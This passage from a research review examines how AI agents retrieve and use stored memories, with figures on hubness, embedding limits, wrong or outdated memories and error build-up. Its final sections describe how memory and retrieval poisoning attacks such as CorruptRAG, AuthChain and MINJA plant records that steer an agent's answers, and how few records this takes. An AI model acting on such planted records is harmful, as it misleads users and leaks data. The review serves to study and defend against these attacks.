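with both lengths measured from the centre. A point near the centre has a small first term, so it is closer on average to everything else. With 100 normally distributed coordinates, a typical point is about 10 from the centre and its expected squared distance to another point is about 200. A point 8.6 from the centre has an expected squared distance of about 174. That looks like a modest difference, but in many dimensions nearly all distances are similar, so a small advantage is enough to put the same point on many lists. Radovanović and colleagues proved that, once the number of dimensions is large enough, this advantage keeps growing as more are added.

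Real data has hubs too. Across 50 data sets, the counts tended to be more unequal when the data had more dimensions (rank correlation 0.62). The correlation was stronger, at 0.80, with the data's *intrinsic dimensionality*, roughly the number of dimensions needed to preserve the distances between points. Because real data forms clusters, the hubs tended to lie near the centre of a cluster. Reducing the number of dimensions removed the hubs only when it went below the intrinsic dimensionality, which can also lose useful information.

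More recent work has found the same pattern in learned embeddings. *Cross Modal Retrieval with Querybank Normalisation* (2021) tested several models that search for videos from a written description and found that each model retrieved a few videos extremely often and others never. *NeighborRetr* (2025) reports many images that almost never appear among the 15 nearest neighbours of any text query. *HypRAG* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which it ran 6,980 queries on 100,000 text passages and kept the top ten results for each. With one method of condensing a passage into an embedding, 97.45% of the passages never appeared. At least 30% would have been left out anyway, because the queries had only 69,800 places to fill, but about 2,550 passages filled all of those places, an average of 27 each.

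In the parcel example, a hub might be a long conversation that touches on damage, delays, refunds and passwords. *When Global Gating Is Enough* (2026) points out that glossaries and overviews are natural hubs, and that an attacker can also create one deliberately. With 1,000 conversations and k = 5, an average conversation would appear for about 0.5% of queries. One that appeared 40 times as often would be in the prompt for a fifth of all customers. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) warns that such records can dominate a language model's input even when only weakly related to the query.

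A hub isn't necessarily harmful. Radovanović and colleagues call an appearance "bad" when the neighbour has a different label from the point it is meant to help classify. Inequality in the counts had almost no correlation with the total share of bad appearances, which depended much more on how often points in the same cluster had different labels. But when a data set has both unequal counts and clusters with mixed labels, its hubs account for many of the bad appearances, so a few records cause a large share of the errors.

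The researchers tested this by reducing the votes of bad hubs in a nearest-neighbour classifier. They multiplied each point's vote by exp(−h), where h is how many standard deviations the point's bad count was above the average. A point two standard deviations above the average therefore kept about 14% of its normal vote. This improved accuracy on the six data sets they show, which they chose for having many dimensions and a fair number of bad appearances. Computing h requires knowing which appearances were bad, so the method relies on outcomes as well as distances.

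### What a single embedding can't rank

Most agents store one embedding per record. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, showed that this limits which groups of records a search can return together. Suppose a memory bank has n records, each with an embedding of length 1 and d dimensions, and the search should be able to return every possible group of k records for some query. Suppose also that each wanted record must score at least 2γ higher than every unwanted one. Then

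C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d

where C(n, k) is the number of different groups of k records. The proof works as follows:

1. Each group needs its own query embedding.
2. For any two groups, some record must outrank another for the first query and rank below it for the second. This forces the two query embeddings to be at least 2γ apart.
3. Only a limited number of points can be that far apart on a sphere with d dimensions, so a search with too many possible groups runs out of room.

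This limit is easy to meet for an agent that retrieves a few records from a small bank. With 1,000 records, k = 5 and γ = 0.1, the formula requires only 13 dimensions, while the embeddings in Yuan, Su and Yao's experiment have 1,536. The requirement grows quickly with k, and a million records with k = 1,000 need at least 3,296 dimensions. The true requirement is higher than the formula's result. When Weller and colleagues adjusted the embeddings directly to fit every pair from 100 documents, they needed more than 18 dimensions, where the formula gives four.

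A similarity search can retrieve any single record, because a query with the same embedding as that record always ranks it first, provided no other record has the same embedding. Retrieving a group of records is harder. A designer might want the agent to retrieve every case in which a manager made an exception, but those cases involve damaged parcels, lost passwords and late deliveries, which are far apart in the embedding space.

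Weller and colleagues also built a test called LIMIT, in which 50,000 short documents list what various people like. Each of 1,000 queries asks who likes a particular thing, and two documents contain the answer. Leading embedding models struggled to find even 20% of the correct documents in their top 100 results, while BM25 was nearly perfect. In a small version with 46 documents, the best embedding model placed fewer than 60% of the correct documents in its top two. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which read all the documents at once, answered every query correctly.

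BM25 did well because the queries and documents used the same words. When the researchers replaced the names of things in the documents with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by more than 89%, compared with 38.9% for one of the embedding models. Switching from embeddings to word overlap therefore removes one weakness but introduces another, sensitivity to synonyms.

The number of dimensions can't fully explain the failures on LIMIT, because directly adjusted embeddings solved the small version with only 12 dimensions. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026) cites later studies that reached the same conclusion, and argues that on realistic tests too, models often perform far worse than their stored document embeddings would allow. A model's embeddings may have enough dimensions to represent the right ranking, but the model may fail to learn how to turn a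 query into the right embedding. *The Voronoi Bottleneck* (2026), a study of product search, attributes 40.2% of 500 failed searches to embeddings with too few dimensions. That figure comes from a manual analysis of failures, which may not easily separate an embedding that is too small from one that is poorly trained. For an agent with a thousand conversations, poor training is more likely to be the problem than too few dimensions.

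### Choosing demonstrations for a robot

The strongest evidence that similarity and utility can differ comes from Li and colleagues' study of a simulated robot arm. Besides the pools with the highest and lowest estimated utility, they tested two other ways of choosing five of a task's 20 demonstrations. One chose the five with a frame most similar to the robot's first camera image, based on embeddings from the image encoder DINOv2, and the other chose five at random. Each method had 760 matched runs over the 19 tasks.

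| How the five demonstrations were chosen | Success on 7 original tasks | Success on 12 further tasks | Success on all 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest utility | 77.5% | 60.0% | 66.4% |
| Most similar | 65.7% | 49.8% | 55.7% |
| Random | 67.5% | 48.5% | 55.5% |
| Lowest utility | 54.6% | 37.5% | 43.8% |

High-utility pools beat the most similar ones by 10.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 16.2 when each task counts once). The advantage was about the same on the 12 further tasks, which weren't in the robot model's demonstration training. Similar pools did about as well as random ones, with an interval of −4.2 to +4.5 points for the difference. Similarity may therefore have helped or hurt a little, but it can't have helped nearly as much as utility did.

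On one task, putting a wine bottle on a rack, the demonstration most similar to the test scenes came 19th out of 20 in estimated utility. Single rankings are noisy, so this case is only an illustration. Across the 60 random pools for each of the seven original tasks, the rank correlation between a pool's similarity to the test scenes and its success averaged only 0.10.

The content of the demonstrations still mattered. When Li and colleagues gave the robot demonstrations of a different task, success fell from 87.9% to 1.7% on tasks from its training and from 26.2% to 0.6% on other tasks. Similarity could often find demonstrations of the right task. The researchers pooled the demonstrations from pairs of tasks and checked which ones were nearest to the camera image. When the two tasks took place in different scenes, the five nearest demonstrations always came from the right task.

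The similarity score failed to separate two tasks that shared a scene and differed only in their goal. On average, 2.5 of the five nearest demonstrations showed the right goal for one task and 2.4 for the other, which is what random choice would give. For the wine-bottle task, the single nearest demonstration showed the wrong goal in 57.5% of scenes. The robot's success rates on the two tasks were 52.5% and 35.0% when it chose by similarity from the combined pool, compared with 70.0% and 47.5% when it could choose only from the right task's demonstrations.

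The advantage of choosing by utility also depended on the size of the pool. On the seven original tasks, it was 12.9 points over similarity with three demonstrations, 11.8 with five and 0.7 with ten. The best ten out of 20 have to include some middling demonstrations, so the choice makes less difference. The best five still beat the full pool of 20 by 7.0 points over two tests. The full pool gave 72.5% success in the first test, and this didn't change when Li and colleagues added a cap that forced more variety among the retrieved frames.

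Choosing by utility requires trial runs, but it may need fewer than the 600 per task that the full procedure used. A simpler method tests ten random pools ten times each and keeps the best. It reached 73.8% on the original tasks, about two-thirds of the way from the score for similar pools to the score for high-utility ones. Removing the five worst demonstrations and choosing at random from the rest gave 70.0%, too close to the 67.9% for random pools in the same test to show a benefit.

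The experiments cover only one version of one robot model in simulation, and only tasks on which it succeeded between 25% and 85% of the time with all its demonstrations. Three other published versions performed no better with the right demonstrations than with the wrong ones, so the researchers couldn't repeat the test on them. Every method also kept the robot's usual search, which uses the four most similar frames from its pool at each step. The results therefore show that similarity to the starting image is a poor way to choose the pool, not that similarity is useless for choosing frames within it. Ranking those frames by the utility of their demonstrations raised success by 4.5 points over the full pool, but this gain could be due to chance.

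### Why similar examples often help elsewhere

In other settings, similar examples clearly do better than random ones. Li and colleagues review studies of language models in which retrieving similar examples improved results, and training the retriever on the model's own scores improved them further. They also describe work on models that learn an image task from pairs of example images. In that work, choosing the nearest example beat choosing at random, even with an ordinary image encoder. A retriever trained to improve the model's performance also beat random choice.

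Part of the difference may be due to the pool from which random examples are drawn. In a labelling or translation task, the pool is large and a random example may have nothing to do with the test input, so selecting by similarity helps by finding one on the right subject. All 20 of the robot's demonstrations already showed the right task, so a random choice would too. Selecting by similarity could only distinguish between demonstrations of the same task, and the differences between them had little to do with success.

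Whether similarity picks a helpful record also depends on the kind of output. Reviews that closely resemble each other usually deserve the same label, so a model that copies the label of its nearest example will usually be right. Li and colleagues stress that a robot produces a long series of actions, each of which changes what it sees next. Two demonstrations can begin with nearly the same image and differ in how the arm approaches the bottle a hundred steps later. In their tests, high-utility pools gained their advantage over low-utility pools in runs that took more than about 130 steps. The first camera image contains little information about which demonstration will help that late in the task.

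A customer-service agent has some of both problems. Similarity would probably separate conversations about damaged parcels from those about forgotten passwords, which is enough to beat a random choice from the whole memory bank. It would help much less in choosing among 20 conversations about damaged parcels, where the useful one might be the one in which the agent asked for a photograph before offering a refund.

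The robot experiments didn't test one part of this explanation. Li and colleagues showed that similarity finds the right demonstrations when two tasks have different scenes, but they didn't run the robot on those combined pools. If the explanation is right, demonstrations chosen by similarity should clearly beat randomly chosen ones there, because about half of the random ones would show the wrong task.

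## What happens when the matching record is wrong, outdated or untypical?

Suppose the refund case in the parcel example was an exception. The customer complained 45 days after delivery, past the shop's 30-day limit, and a manager approved the refund as a favour. The complaint still matches the new one at 0.97. If the new customer has also missed the deadline and the agent follows the record, it gives a refund it shouldn't. Unless it notices the mistake before the conversation ends, it may store the conversation and repeat the mistake with later customers.

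### Wrong advice within one task

*The Compliance Trap* (Chen, Bai and Yuille, 2026) examines how wrong advice affects an agent during a multi-step task. The agents worked on WebArena, a set of tasks on working copies of websites, including a shop, a forum and an encyclopedia. The researchers placed a short memory directly in the agent's context instead of having the agent search for one, so their results show how an agent uses a memory, not whether it would have retrieved it.

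Each memory listed things to do and things to avoid. In one task, the agent had to add a product review. The advice in the helpful memory was to open the product page and click the review button there. The advice in the conflicting memory was to use the "My Reviews" section of the customer's account, because the form on the product page supposedly often failed to load. A control memory contained irrelevant advice about changing a shipping address. The helpful and conflicting memories had the same layout and almost the same length, and both referred to real parts of the website.

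Chen and colleagues divide a memory's effect into three stages. *Entry* occurs when the memory changes the first action it could affect. *Propagation* occurs when that change carries over into later actions, and *recovery* occurs when the agent gets back on a correct course. To study these stages, the researchers let the agent see the memory only at the first step, at every step, or only from the third step on. They compared each run with one on the same task without a memory. The models always chose their most probable output, so there was little random variation between runs.

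Showing the conflicting memory at every step lowered the success rate of all five models, by as much as 20.8 percentage points for Qwen3.5-27B. That drop was 2.4 times as large as when the model saw the memory only at the first step. The control memory lowered its success rate by just 2.6 points, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the loss. Conflicting advice had little effect when it arrived late in a run, which typically lasted about seven steps. The researchers think the agent had already committed to an approach by then.

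They also asked a language model to judge whether the agent's first action followed the wrong advice. The table covers only the runs in which it did, with the memory visible at every step.

| Model | Runs that followed the advice | Success without the memory | Success with it | Loss in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 47 of 75 (63%) | 23.4% | 21.3% | 2.1 (−10.6 to 14.9) |
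| Gemma-4-26B | 42 of 67 (63%) | 38.1% | 30.9% | 7.1 (−4.8 to 19.1) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 53 of 77 (69%) | 26.4% | 17.0% | 9.4 (−3.8 to 22.6) |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 54 of 75 (72%) | 46.3% | 27.8% | 18.5 (3.7 to 33.3) |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 51 of 77 (66%) | 49.0% | 23.5% | 25.5 (11.8 to 39.2) |

The models followed the wrong advice about equally often, in 63% to 72% of runs, but their success rates fell by anywhere from 2.1 to 25.5 points. The models that do best without a memory lose the most when they follow the wrong advice, a pattern Chen and colleagues call the *compliance trap*. Only two of the five intervals for these losses exclude zero, and Gemma-4-E4B succeeded on just one fewer task, 10 instead of 11.

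The choice of tasks also inflates these losses, as the researchers acknowledge. They kept 77 of 684 tasks, all of which had outcomes that changed when Qwen3.5-9B or Qwen3.5-27B was given a helpful or conflicting memory at the first step. Qwen3.5-27B, which had the largest loss, was therefore also used to select the tasks. Gemini-3-Flash wasn't, and the interval for its loss still excludes zero, but tasks that are sensitive to memory for one model may be sensitive for others too.

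Chen and colleagues ran all 684 tasks with memories generated from experience instead of memories written to mislead. Success fell by 1.9 points for Qwen3.5-9B and rose by 1.7 for Qwen3.5-27B. With a stricter relevance threshold, success was 2.3 and 1.7 points lower, respectively, than without any memory, though chance could explain both differences. The larger model gained slightly with three of the four memory formats tried on the full set, so these results give little support to their claim that the harm they found on the 77 tasks is already present there.

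### Tasks with a built-in trap

To avoid selecting tasks by their results, the researchers built MemTrapBench, a set of 231 browser tasks that typically take 15 steps. Each has a correct route and a tempting wrong one. In one task, the agent must choose a particular destination from a menu before sending a refund. The conflicting advice is to click the prominent orange refund button and let the system work out the destination.

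With the wrong advice visible at every step, success fell from 10.8% to 1.3% for Qwen3.5-9B, from 12.1% to 1.3% for Gemma-4-26B, from 22.5% to 1.3% for Qwen3.5-27B and from 32.9% to 6.9% for Gemini-3-Flash. Helpful advice raised success by 25 to 31 points. The control memories changed it by less than 3 points in either direction, so the larger changes came from the content of the advice.

These results confirm that one wrong memory can ruin a task, but the compliance trap looks different when losses are compared with each model's original success rate. An agent that succeeds 11% of the time can't lose more than 11 percentage points. When wrong advice removes nearly all of every agent's successes, the best agent will lose the most points regardless of its ability to resist. The four models lost 88%, 89%, 94% and 79% of their original success rates, and the strongest model lost the smallest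 share.

The advice also took effect later than it did on WebArena. In the three models the researchers examined step by step, it changed the first action in only 0.4% to 7.8% of runs. The memories described a strategy that the agent could apply only after reaching the right page. A test of the first action alone would have missed most of the harm.

On MemTrapBench, these models returned about half the time to the kind of actions they took without a memory, yet they still completed only 1.3% of the tasks. They often recovered too late, after submitting the wrong form or closing the wrong window. A customer-service agent would have the same problem if it sent a refund before reading the delivery date.

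On WebArena, the Qwen models returned to their usual actions in only about 13% of the runs in which the conflicting memory had changed what they did, compared with 31% to 32% for the Gemma models. When Qwen3.5-27B saw the memory only once, it returned to them in 22% of such runs. This suggests that part of the difficulty came from rereading the wrong advice at every step, as an agent does when a retrieved record stays in its prompt.

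### A wrong record among others

A further test on 32 of the trap tasks bears directly on how much a single record matters. Qwen3.5-27B completed 65.6% of them without a memory and 12.5% with one wrong memory. The researchers then changed the memory in two ways:

| Wrong memories in the prompt | Buttons named in the advice exist on the page | Buttons don't exist |
|---|---|---|
| One | 12.5% | 40.6% |
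| One, plus three written for similar tasks | 31.2% | 62.5% |

The three extra memories were also wrong, so they reduced the damage only by making it harder for the agent to tell which advice applied. Advice that the agent couldn't carry out did even less harm. With both changes, the agent did almost as well as without a memory. Gemma-4-26B benefited in the same way when the advice named buttons that didn't exist, but when the buttons were real, the extra memories made no difference to it (18.8% with and without them).

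Correct records can reduce the harm from a wrong one. In an experiment reported in *MemDoctor* (2026), researchers changed stored values in the memory of a Qwen model that answers questions about long conversations with images. The wrong values raised the failure rate by 43 percentage points overall, by 68 points when nothing else in memory supported the right answer, and by 10 points when other records or images did. The model cited the altered record in 97% of its wrong answers.

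In the parcel example, the four conversations that ended with a human could serve as this kind of evidence. But an agent that retrieves only one record would not have them in context, and an agent that retrieves all five might still not use them, because models don't always use the relevant information in their context. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) studied agents that use software tools. The retrieved memories included the current value of a fact in 55 episodes, but the agent acted on it in only 30 of them.

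### Outdated records

A record can also be right when the agent stores it and wrong later. If the shop shortens its refund period from 60 days to 30, a record of a refund given after 45 days becomes a bad example, but its similarity score stays the same. *PACMI* (2026), which proposes a way to track such records, notes that an outdated memory can remain highly relevant and may still be valid as history. The shop might need the old conversation if the customer later disputes the refund.

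*STALE* (2026) tested language models on 400 scenarios in which new information implies that an old memory no longer holds. Models that recognised that a memory was outdated didn't always apply the new information. Questions that assumed the old information was still true also easily misled the models. For example, a customer might ask how to claim under a 60-day policy that no longer applies.

The harm seems to depend on the memory system. *When Does Memory Help?* reports that, with outdated records added, one hybrid system had a harm score of 0.25, the only statistically significant result after correction for multiple tests. Another system scored 0.20 when it used a language model to extract facts for storage, but no more than 0.05 when it used fixed text patterns. The language model had stored altered records that the patterns rejected.

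Xiong and colleagues studied a different kind of change, a shift in the mix of tasks over time. They sorted the test tasks for EHRAgent and AgentDriver into three clusters by similarity and gave each agent one cluster after another. Performance generally stayed close to that of a comparison agent that met the tasks in mixed order, and a driving agent that stored only paths close to the correct one did better. But the comparison agent also deleted some of its records, so the order of the tasks wasn't the only difference.

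This test is fairly mild, because rearranging the tasks doesn't change the right answer to any of them, and an agent that searches by similarity can stop retrieving records from an earlier cluster. After a change in refund policy, by contrast, the old records would still be the closest matches but would now be wrong. All the growing memory banks in the test also admitted only records that had passed a check against the correct answer, so the results don't show how an agent that stores everything would perform.

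### Close matches that the agent doesn't follow

An untypical record can do harm even if the agent doesn't copy it. Xiong and colleagues use the term *misaligned experience replay* for cases where the retrieved task closely resembles the current one but the agent's output doesn't resemble the stored output. They argue that such a record gives the agent little guidance and forces it to rely more on its own reasoning. It also takes up one of the k retrieval slots, which a more useful record could have filled.

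They found these records by tracking how well an agent did each time it had a record in context, and deleted those it had retrieved several times and usually done badly with. They then divided the tasks by whether the retrieved record with the most similar output was one they later deleted. For EHRAgent, task similarity was comparable in the two groups, but outputs resembled the deleted records much less than the retained ones. Deleting the records also improved all three agents' results by about 1 to 4 points when the researchers judged them against the correct answers.

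The improvement suggests that some of these records were harmful, but the low output similarity doesn't show why. The deletion rule selects records that the agent retrieved for tasks it failed. A hard question about health records could make the agent fail and write unusual code, whichever stored record it had retrieved. To tell a bad record from a hard task, a researcher would have to rerun the same tasks with a different stored record.

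The manager's exception could cause either problem. If the agent follows it, a late customer gets a refund. If the agent notices something odd and ignores it, the prompt contains one fewer useful conversation.

### From one task to the next

An agent that stores its own work can pass a mistake on to later tasks, which Xiong and colleagues call *error propagation* in their preprint. Two of their three agents did worse when they stored everything than when they kept a small, fixed bank of correct starting examples. EHRAgent's accuracy was 13.0% when it stored everything and 16.9% with the fixed bank, and AgentDriver's success rates were 32.5% and 40.5%. The third, a network agent, did about equally well either way.

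In the earlier comparison between AgentDriver's own stored paths and corrected ones, the advantage of the corrected paths grew over time when the agent stored every path, or every path that a language model approved. The advantage shrank when the agent stored only paths close to the correct one, and after about 2,000 tasks that agent did slightly better with its own paths than with the corrected ones.

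If errors build up from record to record, the gap should grow, but it could also grow without any build-up. The bank starts with correct paths and gradually fills with the agent's own, so the agent will retrieve its own paths more and more often. The gap will then widen even if each new path is no worse than the last. The test with large random errors doesn't settle this either, because its bank was fixed and bad driving couldn't add more bad records.

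Whether errors build up depends on how closely the agent copies. Suppose it repeats a share a of the error in the retrieved path and adds a new error u in the same direction. If it stores each result and retrieves it for the next task, the error after n tasks is

eₙ = a × eₙ₋₁ + u

If the first record is 4 metres off, and the agent copies half of each error and adds none of its own, the next errors are 2, 1 and 0.5 metres, shrinking towards zero. If it also adds 1 metre each time, they are 3, 2.5 and 2.25 metres, and they approach 2 metres, which is u/(1 − a), where a is the fraction copied and u is the error added. If it copies the whole error and adds 1 metre each time, they are 5, 6 and 7 metres, and they keep growing. Xiong and colleagues didn't measure a, so their results don't show which of these patterns the driving agent followed.

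There is evidence that factual errors in a conversation fade. In *When Errors Become Memories*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) created 144 dialogues and wrote two versions of one reply in each, which differed only in whether a particular claim was true. They independently varied which version went into the memory and which was used to generate the user's next question. This gave four versions of each dialogue, which they continued with two small open models.

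The false claim generally lost influence as the conversation went on, but it lasted longer when it had entered through the memory than through the user's question alone. It could also disappear from the model's ordinary replies but remain in memory, or come back when the researchers asked about it directly. Restoring the correct memory removed 70.2% of the remaining error, correcting the questions removed 27.5%, and doing both removed 98.3%. Because the researchers changed only the claim, the false memory must have caused the later errors. The experiment tested facts within one conversation, so an agent that copies actions across separate tasks may behave differently.

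### When the agent infers the same faulty rule again

Some agents also store rules that they infer from past episodes. This creates a less direct way for a mistake to survive, which Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call *error reproduction*. The agent follows a faulty rule, stores the resulting episodes, and later infers the same rule from them. It might happen like this at the shop:

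1. The agent stores the conversation in which the manager made an exception.
2. It infers a rule from the conversation: "Refund damaged parcels without checking the delivery date."
3. It retrieves the rule while handling 20 more complaints, gives refunds to customers who have missed the deadline, and stores those conversations.
4. It reviews some of its stored conversations and infers the rule again.
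5. The shop finds the first rule and deletes it. The second rule and the 20 conversations are still in the memory bank.

Wang and colleagues describe the risk with three probabilities. The first, q, is the chance that the agent had a faulty rule in its context in at least one of the episodes under review. The second, α, is the chance that the new rule is also faulty when this has happened. The third, η, is the chance that a faulty new rule enters the memory bank. A review therefore adds a faulty rule in this way with probability q × α × η.

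Suppose the agent has 100 stored conversations, 20 of which it handled with the faulty rule in context, and each review covers five of them at random. The chance of including at least one of the 20 is

q = 1 − (80/100 × 79/99 × 78/98 × 77/97 × 76/96) ≈ 0.68

A rule present in a fifth of the conversations reaches about two-thirds of the reviews. If α is 0.3 and η is 0.5, each review adds a faulty rule with a probability of about 0.10, so ten reviews would add about one. But these numbers don't show that the old rule caused the faults. If 30% of the rules inferred from unaffected conversations were also faulty, the old rule would have made no difference.

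Wang and colleagues looked for this pattern in their own agents. They recorded which stored rules the agent retrieved in each episode and treated those rules as the "parents" of any new rule inferred from that episode. They flagged a rule as harmful if test runs that retrieved it succeeded at least 5 percentage points less often than runs that didn't. In most of the six combinations of model and test, rules with a flagged parent were more likely to be flagged themselves. The largest difference was 55 points, for Llama-4-Scout on ALFWorld.

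Wang and colleagues stress that this evidence is only an association. An agent may retrieve certain rules mainly for hard tasks, such as chores with many steps. Those rules would be flagged because the tasks are hard, and so would any new rules the agent inferred from the same tasks, even if all of them were sound. The flags are also noisy because a rule could be flagged after only three retrievals. With three runs, the success rate can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so a harmless rule could easily fall 5 points short by chance. The researchers don't report how many rules were in each group, so it is hard to judge how much the 55-point difference means.

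An agent may also introduce new mistakes when it writes a rule. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) found that agents often group unrelated episodes and draw lessons that are too general. Each rewrite of the memory builds on earlier ones, so small mistakes accumulate. In one comparison, accuracy was 43.2% when the agent kept rewriting its lessons, 50.0% when it could only add new ones, and 76.6% when it kept the original episodes and drew no lessons.

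Wang and colleagues tested the immediate effect of incorrect rules in a controlled experiment, giving Qwen3-Coder-Next 30 tasks from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. It completed 23% of them without any rules, 40% with correct rules and 20% with incorrect ones. The incorrect rules therefore reduced its total by only about one task, a much smaller drop than wrong advice caused on MemTrapBench, but the agent already failed about three-quarters of the tasks without rules, so its score had little room to fall. The rules stayed fixed throughout, so the experiment doesn't show whether the agent would have inferred the incorrect ones again from its own episodes.

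## How few planted records does it take to change what an agent does?

Someone might also have put the refund case in the memory bank on purpose. Suppose a customer who wants an undeserved refund gets the agent to store a conversation in which a complaint much like theirs led to a refund. That conversation would be a *poisoned record*, one that someone adds or alters to change what the agent does. In several studies, one planted record was enough to change the answer to most of the questions tested. In another, six ordinary records made the same kind of attack fail almost every time.

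### Stored, retrieved and followed

Like any other record, a planted text matters only if the agent retrieves it and then follows it, the two conditions that Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, set out for attacks on document search. An agent that chooses what to remember must also store the record first. The chance of success is the product of the three:

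P(success) = P(stored) × P(retrieved, once stored) × P(followed, once retrieved)

If the three steps of an attack had chances of 90%, 80% and 70%, the whole attack would succeed about half the time. Many published success rates cover only one or two of these steps. Lin and colleagues' survey lists one attack that succeeded 76.6% of the time once the agent had retrieved the planted record, but only 35.6% of the time overall, so the agent must have retrieved the record in fewer than half of the attempts.

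A planted record that closely matches the query is more likely to be retrieved and more likely to be followed. If the agent ranks records by how similar their tasks are to the query, a harmful outcome doesn't lower a record's rank. Experience following and the copying effect then make the model more likely to repeat that outcome. The attacker has to predict roughly what the query will be, but doesn't have to change any other record.

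A planted text needs a high similarity score, but it also has to contain something the model can use as an answer. Zhang and colleagues also tested an older method that optimises a text only for its similarity score. The search returned such texts for 99% to 100% of the questions, but the models gave the attacker's answer only 1% to 10% of the time.

### One planted document

Three studies have tested attacks that plant a single document per question. All three assume that the attacker can add a document to the store, as anyone can on a public wiki, and knows in advance which question someone will ask. The attacker can't see inside the search system or the model. Each study used 100 questions from each of three datasets.

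Zhang and colleagues' attack, CorruptRAG, succeeded on 84% to 98% of questions with four GPT models that read the top five documents. *One Shot Dominance* (2025) reports 74% to 90% for the AuthChain attack on six models, from GPT-3.5 to DeepSeek-V3, that also read five documents. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 61% to 91% on four small open models. None of these models is recent, so current ones may respond differently.

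A large document store gave little protection. AuthChain's tests used the datasets' original collections, which hold between 2.7 and 8.8 million documents, and the search still placed the planted document in the top five for 91% to 98% of questions. The planted document competes only with documents close to the question, and there are usually few of those. Zhang and colleagues checked 50 questions in an unpoisoned system and found that most had fewer than three relevant documents in the top five.

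Lu and colleagues' results come from much easier conditions. They kept only the clean passages linked to their 100 questions, which left 115 to 127 passages in one dataset, 200 in another and 9,139 in the third. They then added 100 planted documents, one per question. These made up nearly half of the smallest collection, where each question had only about one clean passage. Success rates were 86% to 91% in the smallest collection, 74% to 80% in the middle one and 61% to 63% in the largest. The datasets also differ in other ways, so the number of clean passages may not be the only reason for the gap in success rates.

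Success rates for the same attack can vary a lot between papers. Two of the teams tested PoisonedRAG, an older attack, with a single planted document, using GPT-4o, the same search model and the same dataset of web questions. Zhang and colleagues measured 61% success, while *One Shot Dominance* reports 25%. The teams may have used different questions, target answers or planted texts, so a ten-point gap between two attacks in different papers is little evidence that one works better.

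The questions in these tests also had no conversation before them. When the AuthChain researchers put three rounds of related dialogue before each question, the attack's success rate with GPT-3.5 fell from 74–90% to 54–61%. They suggest the dialogue sometimes supported the correct answer.

### When planted and correct documents compete

The same researchers varied how many correct documents appeared alongside a planted one. They used 118 questions that GPT-3.5 could answer without documents, and made the planted documents by changing the correct answer in a genuine document to a wrong one. On average, three GPT models gave the wrong answer 32% of the time when half the documents were correct, and 9% of the time when three-quarters were correct.

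A second version of each planted document, written to seem more trustworthy, lost much less influence as the share of correct documents rose. It succeeded 61% of the time when half the documents were correct, and 45% of the time when either two-thirds or three-quarters were. A language model responds to how convincing each document seems as well as to how many agree, so a planted document can succeed even when correct ones outnumber it three to one.

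The researchers also tested cases where planted documents outnumbered the correct ones. As the planted share rose from half to three-quarters, the models' average accuracy fell only from 79.6% to 72.8%. This may be weak evidence that the remaining correct documents kept accuracy up, because the models could have known some of the answers from their training.

In Zhang and colleagues' test, adding correct documents as a defence cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 69% to 14%, but CorruptRAG's only from 97% to 80%. Retrieving more documents didn't help against CorruptRAG, whose success rate stayed about the same when the number rose from five to 30.

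### Six ordinary records

Research on agents' own memory began by assuming that attackers had extensive access. AgentPoison, published in 2024, assumed that the attacker could write directly to the store. Lin and colleagues report that its attack succeeded at least 80% of the time with fewer than 0.1% of the records poisoned, which would be fewer than ten records in a bank of 10,000.

MINJA (2025) needs less access. The attacker sends queries as an ordinary user, and the agent itself writes and stores the harmful records. Its developers reported that the agent stored over 95% of them and that the attack succeeded over 70% of the time on most datasets. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) argues that these tests were idealised because the memory bank held few legitimate records before the attack.

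The researchers repeated the attack on an agent that answers questions about health records and shares its memory among hospital staff. The attacker wanted the agent to return another patient's data when someone asked how long a patient's last stay in intensive care was. The researchers started with an empty memory bank, then added six legitimate records, two of which concerned the same patient.

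| Bank before the attack | Attacker's messages | Records retrieved | Success, GPT-4o-mini | Success, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 2 | 3 | 62% | 53% |
| Six legitimate records | 2 | 3 | 7% | 0% |
| Six legitimate records | 4 | 3 | 6% | 0% |
| Six legitimate records | 4 | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| Six legitimate records | 4 | 10 | 38% | 27% |

Doubling the attacker's messages made no real difference, contrary to what the researchers had expected. Retrieving more records made the attack more successful.

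The GPT-4o-mini results suggest that the legitimate records helped in two ways. First, they kept planted records out of some prompts. Planted records reached the prompt in about 27% of attempts when the agent retrieved three records, 50% with five and 100% with ten. Retrieving ten may have meant retrieving the whole bank, since there were six legitimate records and four planted ones. Second, the legitimate records seem to have made the model less likely to follow a planted record once it was in the prompt. Dividing the success rates by the shares above gives about 25%, 40% and 38%, compared with 62% when the bank started empty. The same calculation doesn't work for Llama, because the researchers describe the corresponding figure as the share of planted records that the agent accepted into memory.

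This also explains why the number of retrieved items mattered here but not for CorruptRAG. When the search retrieved five documents, CorruptRAG's was already among them almost every time, so retrieving 30 couldn't help the attacker much. In the health-record agent, the legitimate records about the patient usually ranked higher, and a longer list included the planted ones too. Retrieving more records to dilute a bad one may therefore bring in a bad one that a shorter list would have left out.

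Sunil and colleagues conclude that the attack would be very difficult in a real hospital system with millions of records. Their experiment gives only limited support for this. It used one pair of patients and one question, and some of the percentages don't correspond to a whole number of successes out of the 50 planned variations. The agent also ranked records by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. Extra instructions in a planted record put it at a disadvantage under this ranking, and a search by meaning might rank it higher. The document studies suggest that millions of unrelated records would add little protection. The legitimate records about the same patient probably protected this agent, and a new patient might have none.

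### Planting a record from outside

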